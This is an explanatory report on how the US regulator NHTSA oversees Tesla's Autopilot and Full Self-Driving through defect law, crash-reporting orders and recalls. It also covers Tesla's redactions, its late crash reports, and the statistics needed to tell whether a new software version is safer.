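# Regulating AI that changes by software update: the US record on Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

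## What are Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and what power does NHTSA have over them?

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance systems made by the American electric-car company Tesla. Each can steer a car and control its speed at the same time, but needs a human driver to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Both depend on neural networks, which are programs trained on many examples rather than built from hand-written rules. Tesla often changes both systems through over-the-air updates, which send new software wirelessly to cars that customers already own.

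The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and enforces recalls. Since 2021 it has overseen Autopilot and Full Self-Driving through crash-reporting orders, defect investigations and recalls. Its powers come from a statute that Congress first passed in 1966, when cars stayed much as they were built. The public record now covers more than five years of NHTSA overseeing AI products that Tesla keeps changing after sale.

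### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving systems on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A system's level depends on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, and noticing and reacting to what is on the road (SAE calls this last part "object and event detection and response").

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
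|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly | Autopilot, FSD (Supervised) |
| 3 | Performs the whole task in some conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic-jam systems on a few luxury cars |
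| 4 | Performs the whole task in some conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions | Robotaxis |
| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a human could | Nothing | None on sale |

The most important legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Traffic law places its duties on the driver. A Level 2 system never takes over the whole driving task, so the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel, and is responsible if the car runs a red light on FSD. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for, and regulators call it an automated driving system.

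An automation level describes how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, not how well the system drives. FSD can take a car across a city without the driver touching the controls, yet NHTSA still classes it as a "partial automation system" in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, reported that the first US customers had received version 15 in late November, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the same version runs in the company's robotaxis. Private cars with version 15 still need a driver. If Musk is right, the same software is driver assistance in a private car and an automated driving system in a robotaxi, because Tesla gives the human a different role in each.

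Tesla's instructions to customers fit the Level 2 label. On its *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* page, Tesla tells owners to use both systems only with a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any moment, and says "the currently enabled features do not make the vehicle autonomous".

### The two products

Autopilot is the older and simpler of the two. Tesla released its first Autopilot software in October 2015 and made a basic version standard on its cars from April 2019. Electrek (2026) described the basic version as a combination of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the car in front, and Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane.

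Tesla began selling FSD in 2016, years before it had the product. The first customers got a "Beta" version in October 2020. It extended automated steering, lane changes and navigation from highways to ordinary streets, which have traffic lights, intersections and pedestrians. By September 2022 about 160,000 drivers in the United States and Canada were testing it, and that November Tesla opened it to everyone in North America who had paid for it. In 2024 the company replaced "Beta" in the name with "(Supervised)".

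In January 2026 Tesla stopped putting Autopilot on new cars in the United States. According to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, new cars come with adaptive cruise control only, and buyers who want the car to steer have to subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. Tesla also ended one-off purchases of FSD in February. Owners who already had Autopilot keep it, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla ends Autopilot, adds 30-day FSD trial for new buyers*, so a defect in it would still affect a very large number of drivers.

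Tesla also keeps changing the systems' names. With version 14.3, it changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 but kept the existing name in the US.

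### How the software changes

Tesla trains the networks at the company, and those in a car stay fixed from one update to the next. Cars send recordings to Tesla. People and software label them, noting for instance fog or a stationary truck. Engineers train new networks on the enlarged collection, test them on examples kept out of the training, and send them to the fleet in a software release. A driver who corrects the car at the same junction every morning does not change how that car behaves the next day. At most, the recording joins the training data for a later version, which also goes to other owners.

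The questions in NHTSA's letter indicate what engineers can adjust. The agency is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. For two pieces of Tesla's software that deal with this, it asked how large the training, validation and test sets were, how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, when Tesla had expanded the data, and where it had set the "classification threshold", or cut-off score. Suppose a network scores each moment from 0 to 1 for how badly something obscures the view, and the car alerts the driver above 0.8. If engineers lower the cut-off to 0.6, the car will catch more real fog but also raise more false alarms, and its behavior on the road will have changed without any retraining. An update can also change what the driver sees and hears. In 2024, according to the same letter, Tesla changed one of its degraded-visibility alerts from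 red to yellow and removed the chime.

Some updates go further and change which sensors a car uses to drive, years after someone bought it. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects and copes with fog and glare better than a camera does. In mid-2021 it began moving to cameras alone, a switch it defended on safety grounds. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage of the visibility investigation, records that as part of this change Tesla developed a system to detect degraded camera vision, and sent it by update to existing cars as well as new ones. The investigation covers cars from as early as the 2016 model year, many of which were built with radar. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, so the cars built with radar have a sensor that FSD no longer uses.

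The second large change was in how the software makes driving decisions. Earlier versions used networks to recognise objects but relied on hand-written rules for many driving decisions. Tesla replaced these with an "end-to-end" network, a single trained system that turns camera images into driving commands. It made the change for city streets in early 2024 but, Fortune (2025) reported, did not extend it to the rest of FSD until the end of that September. This matters to a regulator because engineers can find, read and correct a hand-written rule, whereas in an end-to-end network a behaviour such as stopping at a stop sign depends on a huge number of numerical weights. Engineers correct such behaviour mostly by retraining the network, which can disturb other behaviours.

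Smaller releases arrive quickly. On 9 April 2026, owners were on the v14.3 series and could expect "polish" updates within it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). By 27 August, the latest version was v14.3.7, according to Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026). On 24 October, v14.3.13 was going out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). If Tesla released every number in between, that makes six new versions in 58 days, or about one every ten days. The release notes for v14.3.13 repeated those of the previous version. 24/7 Wall St. took that to mean bug fixes, which is plausible, but owners could not tell from the notes what had changed. Version 15 came next. Musk had announced that its network would be ten times larger, and Tesla planned to distribute it widely by the end of the year.

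Not every car gets every version of FSD. Tesla has fitted its cars with several generations of computer, and v14.3 went first to cars with the fourth, so "FSD" refers to several programs at any given time. Owners don't have to do much to receive a new version. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* describe an option to install downloaded updates automatically overnight while the car is parked.

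### No approval before sale, and none before an update

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal motor vehicle safety standards. The Secretary of Transportation issues these standards through NHTSA. The U.S. Code's *Standards* requires each one to be practicable, meet a need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The U.S. Code (2009) bars a company from selling a new vehicle unless the vehicle meets the applicable standards and has a certificate saying so. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires the manufacturer to provide this certification to the dealer or distributor "at delivery", and bars a certificate that the manufacturer has reason to know is false or misleading. NHTSA does not inspect or approve the car before it is sold, as an authority would under Europe's type-approval systems.

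This barely affects driver assistance. No federal standard specifies how well a Level 2 system must steer, what it must detect, or how it must keep the driver attentive, so manufacturers have nothing to certify there. NHTSA does test some driver-assistance functions for its published car ratings, and in May 2026 it announced that recent Tesla Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark. But the ratings are only advice to buyers, and a car that fails can still be sold.

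The certificate also describes the car only as it was on the day of delivery. When Tesla later sends new driving software, it does not have to certify the car again or get anyone's permission. No standard covers how well the software drives, but an update could still break a standard on another subject, such as brakes or warning lights, and Tesla would then have to recall the cars.

NHTSA knew about this gap a decade ago. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) said that it traditionally writes standards only once a technology is "developed and proven", acknowledged that this takes time, and promised future rules on automated safety technologies. Some commenters on the draft objected that guidance was no substitute for performance standards. The requirement to use objective terms probably makes standards for automated driving harder to write. A regulator can specify the load a seat belt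 must bear, but it is much less clear how to define adequate driving at a busy junction so that every laboratory would test it the same way.

### What counts as a safety defect

The agency therefore relies on its power over defects, which does not require an existing standard. NHTSA explained in the bulletin that this power covers software, which some commenters had doubted. It said that programs, code and data all count as "motor vehicle equipment", as do later software updates. The bulletin is non-binding guidance, but Congress defined equipment to include anything sold for the "replacement or improvement" of a vehicle part, and an update easily fits that definition.

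A recall requires a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The leading decisions on what counts as a defect and as an unreasonable risk date from the 1970s and concern metal parts. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect without explaining why a part fails, if the part's performance record shows a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the parts on the road. Whether it is significant depends on the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, how much the part matters to safe driving, and how badly people get hurt. If the cause is known, NHTSA does not have to wait for failures, and it has expressly applied this rule to software.

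The second route is often unavailable for a neural network. Investigators may be able to show that a car lost track of the vehicle ahead in low sun, even if no one can point to a faulty line of code. They then have to rely on the performance record, counting crashes and, ideally, comparing crash rates with those of similar cars. NHTSA gets many of its counts from the crash-reporting order it issued in 2021.

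In the wheels case, General Motors blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks. The court said that normal operation includes abuse by owners that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and that Congress had not meant to protect only careful drivers who follow the instructions. In 2016 NHTSA applied this reasoning to automated technology, writing that unreasonable risks from "predictable abuse" may be defects. A Level 2 system needs constant supervision, and a bored driver looking at a phone is about as foreseeable as an owner overloading a truck. Tesla can correctly say that the driver was responsible under traffic law, but the car may still have a defect, because the manufacturer has a separate duty.

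Unlike the record of failures, risk concerns the future, and to find a risk unreasonable NHTSA must generally expect a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. The number can be much smaller if the hazard is grave enough. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could set engines on fire, the court accepted even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries as unreasonable. Courts have also treated some failures, including loss of control of the vehicle, as safety defects regardless of how many accidents are likely to follow.

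### From investigation to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation normally works in two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects reports and asks the manufacturer for information, then either closes the file or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, where it examines the design, testing and history of changes in more depth. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports, and upgraded it seventeen months later, on 18 March 2026. The upgrade expanded the investigation from 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million, according to Chakraborty (2026), who called an engineering analysis a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. That requirement comes from the agency's own practice. Congress allows NHTSA to reach an initial decision through testing, investigation "or otherwise", and prescribes no such sequence.

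NHTSA can require companies to provide information during an investigation. In a letter of 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions, and set a deadline of 12 August. A company that fails to answer fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The total for a related series of violations is capped at about $139 million, which a single violation would take more than thirteen years to reach.

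The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* sets out the procedure if NHTSA concludes that a defect exists and the manufacturer will not act. The agency makes an initial decision, sends it to the manufacturer with the supporting information, and publishes a notice. It can make a final decision and order the company to notify owners and remedy the defect only after the manufacturer and any other interested person have had a chance to present evidence and arguments. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall well before this point, so the power to order one works mostly as a threat.

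Even without an investigation, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it relates to safety must tell NHTSA and the vehicles' owners. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the manufacturer to submit its report within five working days. The report must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and its risk, estimate what percentage of the vehicles have it, give a chronology of the events that led to the decision, and explain the remedy. The manufacturer may add details later if it does not yet have them.

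The five-day deadline runs from when someone, ordinarily the manufacturer, determines that the defect is related to safety. A company can therefore study a string of crashes for a year, decide that they reveal a safety defect, and still meet the deadline by reporting within five days of that decision. NHTSA can use the chronology to argue that the company should have decided sooner. To make that argument, the agency needs to know what the company knew and when, which is why so many of the requests in the July letter concern internal tests, emails and dates.

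Once a recall begins, the manufacturer must remedy the defect free of charge. Under the U.S. Code, it may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. Dealers may not deliver new cars with the defect until they are fixed. The manufacturer must file its remedy programme with NHTSA and report on progress for eight quarters. If a repair is inadequate and the manufacturer does not correct it within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give the owner a refund.

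Congress wrote these provisions for repairs done in workshops. They refer to the day an owner brings the car in, and they let NHTSA speed up a slow recall by requiring the manufacturer to find more spare parts or more garages. For Tesla's driving software, the repair is usually another over-the-air update, which can reach most of the fleet within days without a garage visit. The manufacturer's legal duties stay the same, including the duty to make the remedy work. NHTSA can open a further investigation, called a recall query, to find out whether the remedy worked.

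## What do the crash-reporting orders reveal, and what do they leave out?

Before 2021, NHTSA often could not tell whether a driver-assistance system was running when a car crashed. Manufacturers already had to report some deaths and injuries under "early warning" rules. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), those reports arrived quarterly, covered only cases where someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had driver assistance. On 29 June 2021 the agency issued an order requiring companies to report certain crashes within days. Most public counts of Autopilot and FSD crashes come from reports made under that order.

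NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on the agency's existing legal power to make "any person" file reports or answer specific questions. NHTSA said it wanted to find safety defects in quickly changing systems, and it listed "the evolution of the system over time through software updates" among the possible safety problems with Level 2 driver assistance.

### Who must report, and when

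The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it. It covered 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 by May 2026. They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and robotaxi operators. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

The version now in force is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the crash happened on a public road in the United States, the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and at least one of these things happened:

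- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist

An injury counts toward reporting whether or not the person was in the car with the system, and so does an airbag deployment in any vehicle involved. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If a Tesla brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, Tesla may have to report the collision.

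The 30-second window exists because control often passes from the system to the driver just before a crash. Without it, a company would not have to report a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system switched itself off, two seconds before impact. NHTSA also wants reports of crashes involving "mode confusion", when a driver is wrong about whether the system is on. But the window also covers crashes that have little to do with the software. If a driver turns FSD off and carelessly hits a parked car 20 seconds later, Tesla must report it if an airbag deploys. The current definition of "engaged" also includes failed attempts to turn the system on. A report therefore shows that someone used the system, or tried to, around the time of the crash, but not that the system caused it.

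The company must report a crash within five calendar days of receiving "notice" of it. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including data sent by the car, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not the company has verified it. This is stricter than the five-day deadline for reporting a defect, which ordinarily starts only when a manufacturer decides that a defect exists. If important details change, the company must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

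Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face the same maximum penalties as those that fail to answer an information request, and NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue. The maximums have risen since 2021, when they were $22,992 a day and about $115 million in total.

### How NHTSA loosened the order

NHTSA reissued the order in August 2021 without changing its substance. It made larger changes in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect in May 2023, and again in June 2025.

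| Most serious result of the crash | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or harm to a vulnerable road user | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, Level 2 system | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Tow-away, automated driving system | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Lesser crash, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions |
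| Lesser crash, Level 2 system | No report | No report | No report |

The 2025 version also narrowed the vulnerable-road-user trigger, which now requires a vehicle to hit such a person. In 2021 it also covered crashes to which a cyclist had allegedly contributed without being hit. Companies no longer have to file in months when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company has to report each crash.

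Early in President Trump's second term, some speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency kept the order's basic structure but made compliance easier. It explained that it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. It also cited some companies' complaints that rushing made their reports less accurate, and said that most companies contacted it directly after an especially noteworthy crash anyway.

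These are good reasons for allowing five days, since investigators gain little from receiving a report before they are ready to read it. The case for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 tow-away crashes is weaker. NHTSA defended its narrower reporting rules by saying that "fender bender" incidents with minor damage rarely produce useful leads, but a car that needs towing has often suffered more than minor damage. If a car on FSD drives into a ditch, and nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys, investigators may learn as much about the software as they would from a crash that sends someone to hospital. NHTSA still requires tow-away reports for automated driving systems, because those systems do all the driving.

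The changes did not save companies much money. NHTSA's estimate of the time they spend on reporting fell 39 percent, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. At the agency's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, the difference is worth about $1.5 million a year, shared among more than a hundred companies. Some of the drop came from better estimates and companies' growing experience rather than from the new rules.

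In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records fourteen responses, four of them from one person. Most supported the extension but wanted changes. One commenter wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, wanted a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. Other proposals would have added mileage, near misses or independent verification.

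NHTSA rejected all of these and kept the order as it was. It argued that verification would delay reports that are meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh. It also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it could make new figures hard to compare with old ones. The concern is sensible, but the agency had created the same problem a year earlier when it dropped Level 2 tow-aways from the reporting requirements.

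The current order expires three years after NHTSA issued it in April 2025. The agency plans to make it a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue for changes.

### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) shows Tesla's monthly count rising from 135 in March 2026 to 207 in May, 209 in June and 236 in July, the most Tesla has ever reported for one month. We cannot tell from these figures whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other companies' or whether they are getting worse.

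The main problem is that companies do not have to report exposure data, such as how many cars have the system or how many miles people drive with it on. Without mileage, readers cannot calculate a crash rate. Tesla's count rose by 75 percent between March and July, but its crash rate rose only if the miles its customers drove with the systems on grew by less than that. Lambert, who is generally critical of Tesla's reporting, believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers, and accepts that a higher count is not necessarily a problem. Still, Tesla set the record after NHTSA had dropped tow-away crashes from the reporting requirements, so the looser rules cannot explain the rise.

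Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that some cars send detailed crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others send little or nothing. A company whose cars send little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. Suppose two equally safe companies each have 100 reportable crashes. If the first gets automatic alerts and finds 95 of them, while the second relies on its customers and hears about 30, the first will look about three times as dangerous.

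Even with good telemetry, a manufacturer may know that an airbag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. The order requires companies to pass on new information they receive, but not to seek it out. The published files may also count a crash more than once if NHTSA cannot match reports from different companies. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems.

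NHTSA accepts that the data cannot support fair comparisons. It calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" and argues that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This works reasonably well for the agency, which needs only enough information to decide where to look. But the order does not give outsiders the mileage they would need to calculate crash rates or check the safety statistics Tesla publishes.

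### Near misses and ordinary updates

Near misses are a more serious gap, because a Level 2 system depends on a human to correct its mistakes. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the system has failed in a way that could have killed someone, but the order doesn't require a report. It requires one only if the driver also fails to prevent a crash and the crash is serious enough. A version of the software that makes twice as many dangerous mistakes might cause few extra reports, as long as drivers stay alert. Crashes could also rise after an update that reduces mistakes, if drivers come to trust the new version and stop watching the road.

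NHTSA leaves out near misses on the grounds that reporting them would be a burden. That is fair for companies whose cars record little, but Tesla already collects recordings from its cars to train its software, and a driver's sudden correction is an obvious thing to look for. Defining a near miss would be harder. Drivers take over for many reasons, including impatience or a change of destination, so a count of every takeover would be a poor measure of safety. NHTSA would have to specify which ones matter, such as those with hard braking just before a likely collision. For now, it relies on owners' complaints and news reports to learn about failures that did not end in a reportable crash.

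The order does not track updates either. In its response to the comments, NHTSA said it records safety corrections, including those sent over the air, through the separate recall process. That process covers only updates that a manufacturer makes as part of a recall, so Tesla's ordinary releases do not appear in the crash data or the recall records. Only the software version field in a crash report connects a crash to a particular release, and Tesla keeps that field secret.

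### What Tesla hides from the public

Companies may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the name or version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA removes these from the public files but still receives them and can use them in an investigation.

Under the order, companies must keep their confidentiality requests narrow. In the narrative, they must bracket the specific words they want to hide, and they must send NHTSA a letter justifying the request. But once a company files a proper request, the information stays secret until NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the request is valid, so a company can hide a great deal for a long time without NHTSA ever approving its request.

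Lambert found that Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports in every year of the data, and the other two fields in nearly all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. A company could have a legitimate reason to hide some details, such as how an unreleased feature works, but it is much harder to see why almost every crash description would contain a trade secret, particularly when four large competitors publish nearly all of theirs.

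The version is the most important of the three fields for a system that keeps changing. If Tesla released an update in mid-July and crashes at left turns doubled, NHTSA could sort the reports by version and see whether the new software was responsible. An outside researcher could not, because the public files give only the month and year of each crash, and several versions may be on the road in the same month. Even the exact day would not identify the version, because cars receive updates at different times. With the version hidden, the public often cannot even tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD.

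Hiding the operational design domain field also keeps readers from knowing whether the system was designed for the road it was on. A failure on a road it was designed for suggests a fault in the driving software. If the system wasn't designed for that road, investigators would also want to know why Tesla let the driver turn it on there.

State governments cannot see the redacted fields either, even though states license drivers and investigate crashes. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the transportation departments of Virginia and Texas, and others raised concerns about the reports' secrecy or accuracy. The agency replied that federal law prevents it from sharing the information, but that it would keep reviewing companies' claims to see whether it could release more.

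### Fatal crashes in the redacted files

Reporters have identified some of the crashes anyway. The public files include the city, the type of road, the car's model and speed, and the time of the crash. Lambert's news site, Electrek, matches these details to crashes described in police statements and local news stories.

The July 2026 reports included four fatal crashes, which killed seven people. In one, a Tesla Model 3 carrying a rideshare passenger turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, and the passenger and both people on the motorcycle died. According to Lambert, Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged in all four crashes, but the public had not known this about any of them.

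Two earlier cases show why the missing narratives matter. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports give a speed of zero and list driver assistance as "verified engaged". Each car might have stopped because it wrongly detected an obstacle, which would suggest a perception fault, or because the driver had not responded to warnings, which would raise the question of whether it should have pulled over first. The driver might also have braked. The narratives may explain which of these happened, but Tesla has redacted them.

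In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the same kind of matching had identified three more fatal crashes.

This work depends on local news coverage, so it will miss crashes that nobody wrote about. "Engaged" can also mean that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it was not driving when the car crashed. The matches are good evidence that Tesla reported driver assistance in these crashes, but they cannot establish that the software caused any of them.

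### The reports that arrived months late

The order depends on companies reporting their own crashes, and in August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" (AQ25002) into whether Tesla was doing so properly. The agency had found many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal.

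NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the first letter in the audit, was dated 25 September and listed more than 120 reports. Many have consecutive numbers, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches after finding a backlog. The agency asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, why the report was late, and which computer outages since August 2021 might have affected reporting. It had also received information that Tesla might not have reported some crashes that customers had told the company about.

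NHTSA's revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, gives more detail about what had gone wrong. Some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, so the company was going back through "older data" to find any it had missed. Faulty communication parts in some cars might also have stopped information from reaching Tesla. NHTSA asked whether the review of old data was complete. It also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported that crash. Tesla had blamed it on a drunk driver.

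Whether Tesla broke the rules depends largely on when it received notice. If a car's communication module failed and no data arrived, Tesla may not have known about the crash, and the five-day reporting period would not have started. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to flag it, the company is in a weaker position. The order defines notice as information received "from any internal or external source", expressly including reports from vehicles, and makes no exception for data that nobody looked at.

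Late reports are especially harmful when software changes quickly. At the pace of Tesla's releases in autumn 2026, a report that arrives six months late describes software about eighteen versions old. By then the company may have fixed the problem, made it worse or replaced that part of the system, and drivers may have spent months exposed to a defect that NHTSA could have investigated. Delays also make recent months look safer than they were until the missing reports arrive.

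Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty.

### What the order has achieved

Despite its gaps, the order gives NHTSA a steady supply of leads that it did not have before 2021. The agency estimates that it can screen most reports in about 15 minutes, then spend its time on the few that need a closer look.

NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations. It used them, along with owners' complaints, in its investigation of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws while using FSD. The four crash reports that prompted its FSD visibility investigation also came to the agency under the order.

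## Can anyone tell whether a new version is safer than the last?

NHTSA does not collect the mileage data needed to turn its crash counts into rates. Tesla has the mileage, the crash records and a record of which version each car is running, so it is better placed than anyone to compare one release of FSD with the next. But serious crashes are rare and releases are frequent, so a version is usually replaced before the fleet has driven far enough for even Tesla to tell whether it was safer.

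### How many miles a comparison takes

The simplest case is a fleet with no deaths. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. Driving 3/r miles without a death is therefore enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is below r. US traffic kills about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower than that.

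Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe enough to release.

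Tesla's customers drive far more miles than any test fleet. By late April 2026 they were driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD, double the January figure, according to Electrek. At that pace they cover 270 million miles in under ten days. But the 3/r rule applies only if there are no deaths, and Tesla reported four fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged in July 2026 alone. The rule also compares FSD with the national average, not with the previous version.

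A record with no collisions can make a system look safer than the data can show. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, reported that FSD had covered 41.9 million kilometres of European highway by 26 July 2026 without a collision, and called it 8.5 times safer than manual driving. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres, so at that rate FSD would have had eight or nine. But a system that averages three collisions over the distance FSD covered has a 5 percent chance of having none, so the data supported a claim of "at least 2.9 times safer", assuming similar roads and drivers. By September, Tesla's count included three highway collisions, according to Webull, citing Reuters.

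Comparing two versions takes much more driving, because both crash rates are uncertain. Suppose the old version crashes at a rate of r and the new one at 0.8r, a 20 percent improvement. Engineers want an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the "power" of the test), using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The miles needed on each version are roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r + 0.8r) / (0.2r)² ≈ 353/r

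They must wait for about 353 crashes on the old version and 282 on the new one. The table applies these counts to events of different rarity, assuming that every car on FSD runs the same version and that customers drive 29 million miles a day.

| Event | Assumed rate | Miles needed per version | Time needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 32 billion | 3 years |
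| Airbag crash | 1 per 5 million miles | 1.8 billion | 2 months |
| Minor collision | 1 per 1.7 million miles | 600 million | 3 weeks |
| Driver intervention | 1 per 1,000 miles (illustrative) | 353,000 | 18 minutes |

The table understates the difficulty of detecting a change, since several versions are usually on the road at once. In autumn 2026 Tesla was releasing a new version about every ten days. In ten days the fleet drives about 290 million miles and has about 58 airbag crashes. From so few crashes, Tesla could reliably detect a version that cut the crash rate by 46 percent or raised it by 59 percent, but it would often miss smaller changes. An update that made airbag crashes 20 percent more common would cause about a dozen extra crashes in its ten days, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

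Other published estimates are lower because they are for an easier test. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show a 20 percent improvement in the death rate. That calculation treats the human death rate as known, so only the automated system's rate is uncertain, and it does not require an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

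### Can Tesla use more frequent events?

The obvious alternative to counting airbag crashes is to count something that happens more often. Tesla records minor collisions, in which a car's speed changes abruptly by at least 8 km/h but no airbag deploys. These are about three times as common as airbag crashes. Tesla also tracks how often emergency braking activates and how often drivers intervene. If drivers intervene once every thousand miles, Tesla could detect a 20 percent change in that rate within half an hour of a full release.

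A change in the intervention rate is harder to interpret. Drivers intervene less when the software improves, but also when they come to trust it too much. A version that brakes late but smoothly might provoke fewer interventions than a cautious one that annoys drivers. Before using interventions to measure safety, Tesla would need to show that versions with fewer interventions also have fewer serious crashes, and that requires the scarce crash data it was trying to do without.

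Reuters (2026) interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine people who had labelled video for Tesla. The labellers' office in Utah had two large screens showing miles between interventions, and one former employee said the number went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. Two others said each update made some driving behaviours better and others worse. Their accounts are second-hand, since Reuters did not see the videos, but they fit what engineers would expect from retraining a single large network.

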